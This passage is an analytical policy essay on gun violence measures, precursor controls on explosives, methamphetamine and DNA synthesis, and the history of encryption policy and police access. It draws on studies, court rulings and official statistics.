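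Charles Branas and colleagues (2018) randomly chose vacant lots in Philadelphia for cleaning and planting, and gun violence fell by 29% around the treated lots in poor neighbourhoods. One plausible reason is that dealers had been hiding guns in the weeds. Cleaning a vacant lot costs much less than treating one gunshot wound, and it restricts nobody's rights.

Searching large numbers of people for guns did much more harm. New York police made about 685,000 street stops in 2011, most of them of Black and Latino people, and found a gun in fewer than one stop in 500. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the police were carrying out the stops unconstitutionally. Between 2011 and 2015, stops fell to fewer than 25,000 a year and annual murders fell from 515 to 352. The drop in murders is evidence against supporters' claim that the stops kept people from carrying guns, though something else may have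 been pushing murders down at the same time.

### Locked classrooms and drills

American schools adapted to mass shootings after two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. By 2016 about 95% of state schools practised lockdowns, and many had hired guards or installed cameras. The evidence is strongest for locking classroom doors. An official commission on the 2012 Sandy Hook shooting reported finding no case of a gunman breaching a locked classroom door.

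Armed guards have a poorer record. Jillian Peterson and colleagues (2021) examined 133 school shootings and attempted shootings over four decades and found that the death rate was 2.8 times as high where an armed guard was present. Schools with more reason to fear an attack may be more likely to hire guards, so the comparison does not show that guards make shootings deadlier, but it also gives no sign that guards make them less deadly. In Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school. Although 376 officers came to the school, 77 minutes passed between his arrival and his death.

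Active-shooter drills frighten some children. Researchers at Georgia Tech, working with the campaign group Everytown, studied social media posts from the communities around 114 schools and found that signs of anxiety and stress rose by 42%, and signs of depression by 39%, in the three months after a drill. Social media posts are an indirect measure of distress, and Everytown opposes some kinds of drill. But nobody has shown that realistic simulations, with actors and fake gunfire, save more lives than calmly teaching children to lock a door and keep quiet. Fewer than 3% of murders of American children happen at school, so drills expose tens of millions of pupils to possible distress to prepare them for a rare event.

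### What owners would lose

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of American gun owners said that protection was a major reason for owning a gun. About three in ten named hunting, and a similar share named sport shooting. Any restriction burdens these people, even those who would never harm anyone. A waiting period that saves a suicidal man could also leave a woman unarmed for a week after her former husband threatens her.

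Researchers don't know how often guns prevent crimes. The government's crime survey implies that Americans use guns in self-defence about 60,000 to 70,000 times a year, while Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz (1995) estimated 2.5 million from a telephone survey. The government survey misses some cases because it asks about self-defence only when people have already said that someone tried to commit a crime against them. The telephone survey is prone to overcounting. There were about 190 million American adults at the time, so if one respondent in a hundred wrongly reported a defensive use, perhaps by misremembering its date, the estimate would be nearly two million too high. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* says that few studies support strong claims about how gun laws affect self-defence, hunting or recreation, so people weighing the measured benefits of gun laws have little evidence about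 the drawbacks.

### Gun kits and the courts since 2022

In June 2022, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the US Supreme Court struck down New York's rule that people had to show a special need before they could carry a handgun in public. It also held that modern gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulating guns, and that judges may not uphold a law by weighing its benefits to public safety, such as preventing deaths. Seven months later, RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) raised to "supportive" its rating of the evidence that giving carry permits to anyone who qualifies, as the ruling requires, increases gun violence.

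Many restrictions remained in force under the new test. In 2024 the Court voted 8–1 to uphold the federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders, and in January 2025 it declined to hear a challenge to Maryland's handgun licensing law.

Hobbyists have always been allowed to make guns at home in most of the United States, but few did because it took skill. Companies then began to sell kits of nearly finished parts by post, without serial numbers or background checks. Police reported about 1,600 untraceable home-made guns to the federal firearms agency in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the agency ruled that kits which a buyer could readily turn into a working gun counted as guns, so sellers needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, at least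 for kits that need little work.

The rule depends on regulating the few companies that were supplying most of the kits. It does less about people who make parts on 3D printers from designs that circulate online. Printed guns have improved since the first one appeared in 2013, and police in several countries have seized them, but they remain a small part of the supply wherever ordinary guns are easy to get. Strict licensing makes home production more attractive. In Japan, which has some of the world's tightest gun laws, a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 with a gun he had made himself. But Japanese police had recorded only one death from a criminal shooting in all of 2021, so homemade guns have not come close to cancelling the effect of scarcity.

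### American homicides since 2020

American homicides rose by almost 30% in 2020, the largest annual rise on record. Americans also bought a record number of guns that year. Homicides began to fall in 2022, and the FBI estimated that there were 16,935 murders in 2024, 15% fewer than in 2023. In January 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice, a research group, reported that homicides had fallen by 21% during 2025 in the 35 cities it tracks. The council thought the national rate for 2025 could be about 4 per 100,000 people, the lowest since records began in 1900.

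The stock of guns grew throughout this period, so it can't explain why homicides rose and then fell, though it may help explain why the American rate remains several times that of Britain or Australia. Plausible causes of the fall include the end of the pandemic's disruption to schools and services, federal money for cities, and focused policing, but researchers have not yet separated their effects. The fall does not prove that wider gun-carrying after *Bruen* did no harm, because homicides also fell in states whose carry laws did not change, and a modest increase due to the ruling would be hard to see within such a large national decline.

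### Australia after Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father legally owned six guns. *Australia to buy back guns, toughen laws after Bondi massacre* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Australians had more than 4 million guns by then, more than before Port Arthur. Three decades of purchases had more than replaced the guns destroyed in the first buyback, though the population had also grown by about half, so the number of guns per person had probably fallen.

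On 20 January 2026, Australia's parliament passed a law that limits gun licences to citizens, tightens background checks, restricts imports and sets up a national buyback. The Independent's *Australia PM hails ‘unity and urgency’* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed the attackers would have held no guns under these rules. If he is right, it is because the father was not a citizen and could not have held a licence. New South Wales has also limited recreational hunters to four guns and farmers and sport shooters to ten, but that limit alone would still have allowed him at least four. The opposition voted against the law, objecting that guns are tools of the trade for many Australians.

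The buyback has gone more slowly than the one in 1996. The national scheme stalled over who would pay for it, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory refused to join. Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns* reports that Queensland's premier argued that good people should be able to have guns and terrorists should not. But the father at Bondi had been granted a gun licence, so a state that relies on telling the two apart needs very good checks.

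New South Wales began collecting guns on 2 November 2026 and took in 1,949 in the first month, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Owners had applied to hand in another 8,946. Together these are about 4% of the 274,000 guns that the state says owners could return. It is hard to predict the final total from the first month, because only six police stations were taking guns in November and, as UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales* reports, all their appointments were full. But existing owners do not yet have to give up guns above the new limits, and some have a reason to wait if they expect the state's opposition to win the next election and keep its promise to abolish those limits for farmers and sport shooters.

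## Controls on the ingredients of bombs, drugs and pathogens, 1972 to 2026

A bomb or a dose of a drug works only once, unlike a gun, so anyone who wants more has to make or buy more. A government that can't keep such products from people may therefore still be able to control their ingredients. A *precursor* is an ingredient, usually with lawful uses, that can be used to make a dangerous product. Controlling precursors appeals to regulators because amateurs can often make the final product at home but not its ingredients. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) gives the example of methamphetamine, a stimulant that people can make in small home laboratories but whose key ingredients come from large industrial plants.

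Officials first choose which substances to control, weighing how useful each is to criminals against how many other people need it. They then limit who can buy them, for example to people with a licence or a registered business. Sellers have to report suspicious orders, such as a large one from a customer who can't explain what it is for. Companies that store the substances have to guard them, keep records and report losses, so that the police can look for whatever has gone missing. Limits on buyers are a restriction, while reporting and record-keeping are closer to avoidance, because honest customers can still buy but a bomber runs a greater risk of arrest.

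Controls on an ingredient can fail even if only a tiny share of it is diverted. In 2012 insurgents in Afghanistan could meet their needs with 0.1% of the output of one fertiliser in neighbouring Pakistan, according to *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. A control that kept 99% of that fertiliser in lawful hands would still have let through ten times as much as the insurgents needed.

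### Fertiliser in Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, at first made most of its bombs with gelignite, a commercial explosive. By 1972, strict controls and army patrols were making gelignite harder to get. Lord Windlesham, a minister, told the House of Lords that the bombers were therefore turning to farm and garden chemicals (Hansard, 1972). More than two-thirds of the explosive material they had used so far that year was ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, or sodium chlorate, a weedkiller.

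British law had required licences for explosives since 1875, but it covered only substances made to explode, which excluded weedkiller. Ministers extended it to anything that could serve as an explosive and that terrorists seemed likely to use. From 1 June 1972 people in Northern Ireland needed a licence to make, sell or buy the controlled forms of the weedkiller and the fertiliser, and from July they needed one to keep them. Farmers could switch to another fertiliser for about £2 a ton more.

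Members of the House of Commons supported the order, but several expected it to do little. In the debate in Hansard, John Maginnis, the member for Armagh, compared it to pub closing time, which he said never stopped a man who wanted a drink. Others pointed out that the chemicals remained on sale in England and the Irish Republic, and that most customs posts on the border closed at about 6 p.m. The Republic introduced its own controls on 10 August, under the Irish Statute Book's *Explosives (Ammonium Nitrate and Sodium Chlorate) Order, 1972*.

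Enoch Powell objected to the whole approach. He said people in England could buy the same chemicals but did not make bombs with them, so the cause of the bombing had to be political. He thought violence worked because people had lost confidence that Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom, and that a government that restricted one substance after another was ignoring this.

The controls did not stop the bombers from getting fertiliser. In 1996, 24 years later, a minister quoted in Hansard's *Terrorist Bombs* still called it their main and most common ingredient. The National Academies concluded that controls on individual chemicals had left the IRA able to change its tactics and do as much damage as before. The bombing mostly ended with the ceasefires of the 1990s and the peace agreement of 1998. This supports Powell's point that the cause was political, though the agreement did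 not give the guarantee of union that he wanted. The controls may have made bomb-making slower and harder for the IRA, and may have stopped less capable people from making bombs, but nobody has measured either effect.

The 1972 order stayed in force until September 2014. Northern Ireland now divides a longer list of chemicals into two tiers, with different licences and duties for each, according to the UK government's *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*.

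### Oklahoma City, Oslo and the European rules

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate fertiliser, killing 168 people. Congress did not pass a law on sales of ammonium nitrate until 2007. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules under it in 2011, but had not put them into force by 2018, when the National Academies published a report on bomb ingredients. The Academies thought rules for a single chemical would not be enough, because bombers had too many alternatives. They sorted 28 chemicals into three groups, according to the kinds of bomb each could be used in, whether bombers had used it before and whether it depended on other ingredients. They advised officials to keep revising the list.

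On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people in Oslo with a fertiliser bomb and then shot dead 69 more at a youth camp. His suppliers believed he was a farmer. Months earlier, Norwegian customs had sent the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a company in Poland. His name was on it, but nobody followed it up before the attack. An official commission concluded in 2012 that the service could have got onto his trail, but did not say that this would have prevented the killings.

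The European Union had begun work on precursor rules before the Oslo attack, and adopted its first regulation in January 2013. The regulation let each country choose between banning sales of the listed chemicals to the public, licensing buyers and registering purchases. By 2017 the European Commission considered precursors still too easy to get. One weakness was poor awareness of the rules in the supply chain, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018).

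Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, is stricter and more uniform. Members of the public can buy the restricted chemicals only if their country offers licences and they hold one, and countries can no longer allow sales that are only registered. Businesses can still buy, but sellers must check who they are, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and the rules cover online marketplaces. The check on business buyers would have been the relevant safeguard against someone like Breivik, but the seller would still have had to realise his story was false.

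The National Academies considered four approaches for the United States: a ban on sales to the public, licences, a registry of purchases, and voluntary training and outreach on top of existing rules. None was clearly the best. A stricter rule would keep chemicals from more attackers, but would also burden honest people more and increase the risk that attackers would switch to other means. Early evidence from Europe showed fewer precursors on the market and better leads for investigators, along with some harm to businesses and users, but it did not show that fewer people had died. Attackers also had other methods. Most recorded explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material, and terrorists had recently killed people with knives, guns and vehicles.

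### The lapse of the American site rules

American federal controls concentrated on factories and bulk shipments and did not cover most shops and websites. The main protection against theft from chemical sites was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, set up in 2007, which covered about 3,300 high-risk sites, according to Chemistry World. Operators had to report their dangerous chemicals to the government, write a security plan and admit inspectors. They could also have the government check new staff for links to terrorism.

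Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer recess, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, still lists it as expired in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. The agency can't require sites to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and it no longer inspects them under the programme. It offers voluntary advice instead.

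Leaders of chemical industry associations have pressed Congress to revive the lapsed rules, according to 3E, a trade news service. Under the programme, the government compared job applicants' names with its list of suspected terrorists, which companies can't do themselves.

### A shortage of methamphetamine in 1995

The drug trade offers better evidence on how long precursor controls work, because police regularly buy drugs and record the price and purity, and hospitals record the harm. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors used nationally to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied what happened before and after. Because the shutdown was sudden and its date was known, a sharp change in several measures soon afterwards was probably its effect.

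| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
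| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

The price by itself understates the shortage. If the highest price and the lowest purity occurred together, buyers were paying 13.5 times as much for the same amount of pure drug. The price returned to normal after four months, but purity took much longer to recover, so buyers were probably still getting less for their money at that point. Methamphetamine use also fell, by 55% among people the police arrested.

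There was no good evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially. This fits poorly with the common claim that drug users steal to pay for their habit, though higher prices may have led some users to quit and others to steal more.

Eighteen months of relief still benefited the people who stayed out of hospital, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, credited the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubted that it would be easy to repeat with cocaine or heroin. The study also covers a single event, without a comparable country or group of states that escaped the shortage, so it can't establish how fast supply would recover elsewhere.

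### Cold medicine and production in Mexico

Congress had been trying to control the same precursors since 1988, when it regulated them in bulk powder form. It extended the rules in 1993, 1996 and 2000. As Dobkin and colleagues describe, illicit drug makers responded each time by switching to products the rules did not yet cover, and by the early 2000s many were using ordinary cold medicines.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines out of customers' reach, and most also required identification. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that had just adopted limits with those in states that had not. They adjusted for differences between states, national changes from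 month to month and each state's own trend.

The limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Most of those that disappeared were small, so domestic production probably fell less, by about 25%. The researchers counted the drop in laboratories as a success in itself, because laboratories produce toxic waste. But they found no rise in the price after adjusting for purity, no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces or in hospitals, and no change in arrests. Drug tests miss many users who are neither tested at work nor admitted to hospital, but the price and arrest data also gave no sign that use had fallen.

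Methamphetamine imported from Mexico made up for the fall in American production. When Mexico restricted imports of its precursors in 2008 and 2009, some production moved back to small American laboratories, according to Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker. Large producers in Mexico later switched to other starting chemicals. The Bureau of Justice Assistance (2019), part of the US Justice Department, lists precursor controls among the reasons that production moved to "super labs" run by Mexican criminal organisations. By then, according to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Seizures Continue to Climb in the Midwest* (2019), Mexican methamphetamine was over 90% pure and 71% cheaper than in 2005.

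The cold-medicine limits did not cause all of that change, because traffickers would have had reasons to build large laboratories anyway. But the limits removed small domestic competitors without stopping Americans from getting the drug. People living near American home laboratories benefited when these closed, while Mexicans had to live with more powerful gangs. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found a similar pattern in the Czech Republic, where most producers had worked on a small scale. After the Czech limits, organised crime and foreign groups became more involved, with no clear improvement in health.

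### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and posts it to her. The same service could in principle supply genetic material from a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Many companies therefore use software to compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms before they fill it. Most orders match nothing of concern and go ahead. A specialist examines any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of a pathogen. Staff also check who the customer is, where she works and whether the order fits her research. They can then ask for more information, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

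Gene synthesis companies began screening voluntarily. In 2009, a group of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common protocol for checking both orders and customers and has claimed that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A company that screens has to pay for software and specialists, and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

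In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they followed its screening framework. The rule did not cover buyers without federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and, within 180 days, to prepare a plan for covering these other buyers. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, urged the office to involve Congress sooner, because extending the rules to all buyers would need clearer legal authority.

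As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had finished the revision, according to a summary by the legislative news service Legis1 (2026). *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* reports that the 2025 order paused the framework without replacing it, and that no country has passed a law requiring all DNA suppliers to screen. California's screening requirement covers only one of the state's university systems.

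Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make American rules compulsory. It would require the Commerce Department to make companies screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and says that many leading American companies already meet its standards. If so, the law would cost them little and would mainly affect companies that don't screen. In July the bill was still competing with four others.

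Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but companies can choose whether to follow it. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it can become law.

No attack using DNA ordered from a company is publicly known, so nobody can say how many attacks screening has prevented. AI systems can now design DNA sequences, which makes it more important for companies to keep their screening software up to date. It also makes the companies a more useful place to stop an attack, because a dangerous design does no harm until someone makes the DNA.

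### What makes a control last

Controls work best when there are few suppliers. The DEA could disrupt a national drug market by closing two companies, while a fertiliser rule has to work in thousands of farm shops and on websites whose suppliers are hard to trace. DNA synthesis is still concentrated in fairly few companies, but laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA. ARI wants Congress to give regulators clear authority over these machines too, since each one sold adds a place where somebody has to check what is being made.

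Controlling an ingredient's few suppliers does little if criminals can use something else instead. Methamphetamine makers switched to other ingredients, but someone who wants a particular gene can't substitute a different one. The Academies suggested that substitution could also protect the public. If manufacturers replaced the ammonium nitrate in some instant cold packs with a harmless salt that cools just as well, shops would not need to check sales of the packs.

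Honest users also have to find the rules tolerable, or they will press politicians to drop them. Showing identification for cold medicine is a small nuisance, and most farmers could bear £2 a ton. But even small burdens are harder to justify to millions of people when drug use does not fall, as was the case after the American limits on cold medicine.

Criminals can exploit any difference between countries' rules. Ireland matched Northern Ireland's controls within ten weeks, but the United States and Mexico tightened theirs years apart, and drug production moved across the border and later back. DNA is even easier to send abroad than drugs. The Cotton bill would therefore cover every company that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Foreign companies that want American business would have a reason to screen, but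 the bill would not affect those that sell only elsewhere.

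## Policing after strong encryption, 1976 to 2026

Encryption is a set of mathematical procedures that scramble a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It has no physical ingredients that a government could control. The same procedures protect bank payments, hide drug deals, and let criminals lock victims' files for ransom. The American government spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption scarce, or at least to ensure that the police could read encrypted messages. After it gave up, the police had to look for evidence elsewhere.

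### Public keys and end-to-end encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that removed this need, public-key cryptography. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that each person has two linked keys. Anyone can use Alice's public key to scramble a message to her, but only her private key can unscramble it. A shopper can therefore set up a secure connection with a website she has never visited. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, the first widely used system of this kind.

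Most email is encrypted on its way to the email company and again on its way to the recipient, but the company can read it in between and give it to police who have a warrant. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company has no readable message to hand over. WhatsApp turned this on for all of its roughly one billion users in 2016.

### Export rules and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

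Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but federal law classed it as a munition. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that even putting free encryption software online required an arms export licence. The government readily approved only weak products, so many companies sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. Exported software often used keys of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, spent eight days using idle computers to break one connection made with the export version of the Netscape browser.

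In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people public-key encryption for email. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal authorities investigated him for nearly three years for exporting munitions without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's code as a book. The export rules did not stop anyone from sending the book abroad, where a reader could scan the pages and run the program.

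### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered companies strong encryption that they could export freely, provided the government could still read the encrypted messages. The method was *key escrow*, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. The National Security Agency (NSA) had drawn up the plan in a hurry after learning that AT&T was about to sell a telephone scrambler. AT&T agreed to replace the scrambler's encryption with the government's new Clipper chip and recalled the original model.

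Before two people could talk on Clipper phones, each phone had to receive a 128-bit block of data from the other. The block contained the sending chip's serial number, the key for that call and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering. The call's key was scrambled with a second key, unique to the chip. Police who tapped the call would read the serial number and send it to two escrow agencies, each of which held half of the chip's unique key. With both halves, police could unscramble the call's key and use it to unscramble the call.

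The receiving chip could check only the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values, and not the serial number or the scrambled key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that a user could try made-up blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The other phone would then accept the call with its strong encryption intact, but the block would be useless to the police.

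NIST (1994), the federal standards institute, replied that the Clipper system had met its basic objective and that companies were free not to use it. But because the system was voluntary, a criminal who knew that the government had a copy of his key could buy a different product. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on Clipper.

A longer checksum would have made Blaze's trick impractical, and officials went on promoting key escrow in software for several years after he exposed the flaw. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the policy ended because industry persuaded the government that escrow would hold back the growth of American technology companies abroad. That explanation fits the timing better than Kehl and colleagues' view that Blaze's discovery was the final blow to the chip.

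### The Bernstein case and the rules of January 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled the next year that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech, and an appeals court panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never decided the question.

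Officials had been relaxing the export rules since 1996. They moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list, then allowed longer keys for companies that agreed to keep copies of them, and later dropped that condition. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single government review. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, credit both the courts and the executive with ending the restrictions. Commercial pressure also contributed, because foreign companies were already selling strong encryption and experts projected that the export rules would cost American firms billions of dollars.

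The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, which was one of their purposes. Blaze thinks the dispute did lasting harm because it preoccupied cryptographers while engineers were designing the foundations of the web.

### FREAK and Logjam

After 2000, many websites and programs still supported the weak export versions of encryption, mostly because nobody had removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker on the same network as someone else, such as a café's wi-fi, could alter the first message from that person's browser to a website so that it requested export-grade encryption. Many websites replied with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to be secure, and the researchers could break a 512-bit RSA key within hours using about $100 of rented computing. The attacker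 could then read or change what passed between the browser and the site. More than a third of encrypted websites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's, still supported the weak keys.

Two months later David Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a similar attack on an export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. The attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Most of these used the same underlying number, so the researchers could break each new connection in roughly a minute after about a week of preparatory computation.

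There is no public evidence that criminals used either flaw on a large scale. The known harm is that millions of people were exposed and companies had to make urgent repairs. American rules had required the weakness in the 1990s to help American spies. By 2015, when engineers were repairing it, anyone with $100 could use it.

### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

Since 2001, American courts have counted the wiretaps in which police encountered encryption. The first year in which any jurisdiction reported that encryption had defeated a wiretap was 2012, when officials could not decipher the messages in four of them, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012*. Virtually every mobile call was already encrypted before then, as Blaze pointed out in an analysis of the 2010 figures that Schneier quotes in *Cryptography and Wiretapping*. But that encryption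 ended at the phone company, where police could still listen.

That changed when people moved to apps with end-to-end encryption. The table adds together the federal and state counts from the office's *Wiretap Report 2015*, *Wiretap Report 2024* and *Wiretap Report 2025*, and from its summaries for 2019 and 2020.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Could not decipher | Share of all wiretaps not deciphered |
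|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 14% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) cited the 2015 wiretap figures as evidence against official warnings about encryption. The figures supported that argument at the time, but by 2019 the number of wiretaps that encountered encryption had risen more than thirtyfold.

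The reports may still understate the problem. Prosecutors filed no report on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, and excluding those raises the share not deciphered to 35%. Police may also not apply for wiretaps they expect to be useless. emptywheel's *FBI Has Been Not Counting Encryption's Impact on Investigations* (2016) suggested that the FBI often failed to record encryption, either because it got the information some other way or because it did not want to reveal that it could. A 2021 study by the courts' research centre, cited in JD Supra's *Warranted Wiretapping*, found that prosecutors interpret the reporting rules differently.

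A wiretap that encounters encryption may still pick up ordinary calls and texts. Police made 5,633 arrests from wiretaps in 2025, compared with 4,448 in 2015, even though judges authorised 58% fewer wiretaps. This may partly be because investigators now save wiretaps for larger cases, but the ones they use still produce evidence.

### Records, seized phones and hacking

Even when police can't read a message, they can often find out who sent it, to whom, when and from where. Phone companies and many apps keep such *metadata*, but Signal, an encrypted messaging app, keeps little of it. When a federal grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected.

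Messages also end up in cloud backups. Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK's encryption 'backdoor'* explains that, by default, Apple keeps its own keys to data in iCloud, its online storage service. With those keys, Apple can help a customer who loses her phone recover her photos, and can decrypt them for police who have a lawful order.

Police can also try to open the phone itself. In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI got a court order telling Apple to write software that would remove the limit on guesses at the passcode of Farook's iPhone, and Apple refused. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* says the case made encryption a topic for the dinner table. In March 2016 the FBI dropped its demand because an outside company had got into the phone, reportedly for about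 $900,000.

Tools for extracting data from phones have since become common. In 2020 the research group Upturn found that at least 2,000 American police agencies had them. The tools often depend on flaws that manufacturers later repair, so police may be unable to open a phone that they could have opened a year earlier. A phone can reveal far more about its owner than a wiretap can, and American police have generally needed a warrant to search phones since 2014.

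Courts sometimes let police hack a suspect's device remotely. In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a child abuse site that concealed its visitors' locations. It kept the site running for 13 days and, under a single warrant, used malware to identify more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. By 2017 the FBI had counted about 350 arrests in the United States and 548 elsewhere. It also reported that authorities had identified or rescued more than 300 abused children.

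The operation was troubling because the FBI had itself kept a child abuse site online, and because several judges ruled that a magistrate in Virginia had no power to authorise searches all over the country. Most courts admitted the evidence anyway because the agents had acted in good faith, and in December 2016 the rules changed to allow such warrants. In at least one case, prosecutors dropped charges rather than reveal how the malware worked. Police who rely on secret software flaws also have a reason to leave them unrepaired, even though the flaws endanger everyone else who uses the software.

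Informants, whom political police used against the anarchists, are still effective against groups that use encryption, because any member of a group chat can show its messages to the police.

### EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM

Some criminals trusted specialist phones more than ordinary apps. EncroChat sold modified handsets with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 customers. In 2020 French police, working with the Dutch, took control of the system through its servers in France and read messages for about two months. British police said the messages had let them act on more than 200 threats to life. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and almost €900 million in seized or frozen assets.

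In early 2021 Belgian, Dutch and French police read messages on Sky ECC, an encrypted network with about 70,000 users. Many of its customers then moved to ANOM, an encrypted phone service that the FBI was secretly running with help from the Australian police. An informant had offered ANOM to the FBI in 2018 and sold its phones through distributors whom criminals trusted. The FBI received a copy of every message. ANOM's active users tripled to about 9,000 after Sky ECC closed, so in this case the move to another network helped the police. By the time the operation ended in June 2021, police had read 27 million messages, made more than 800 arrests and seized over eight tons of cocaine.

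Defendants have challenged all three operations. English law generally bars prosecutors from using messages intercepted in transmission, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal admitted EncroChat messages because police had taken them from storage on the phones. France kept its method secret, which made the evidence hard for defendants to test. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that criminal courts must disregard such evidence if the accused can't effectively challenge it and it is likely to have a major influence on the verdict. Australia's parliament passed a law the same year to protect ANOM evidence from challenge.

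These operations worked because each network was a chokepoint, with few operators and users whom police regarded as overwhelmingly criminal. Police could not justify reading everything on WhatsApp in the same way. Cocaine remained easy to buy after the arrests, and EU countries seized a record 419 tonnes in 2023.

### The dispute over "going dark"

Police complaints intensified in September 2014, when Apple and then Google announced that they would encrypt phone contents by default. James Comey, then FBI director, argued that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law". Officials call the loss of access "going dark". The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* describes how the argument began with live communications and expanded to include stored data.

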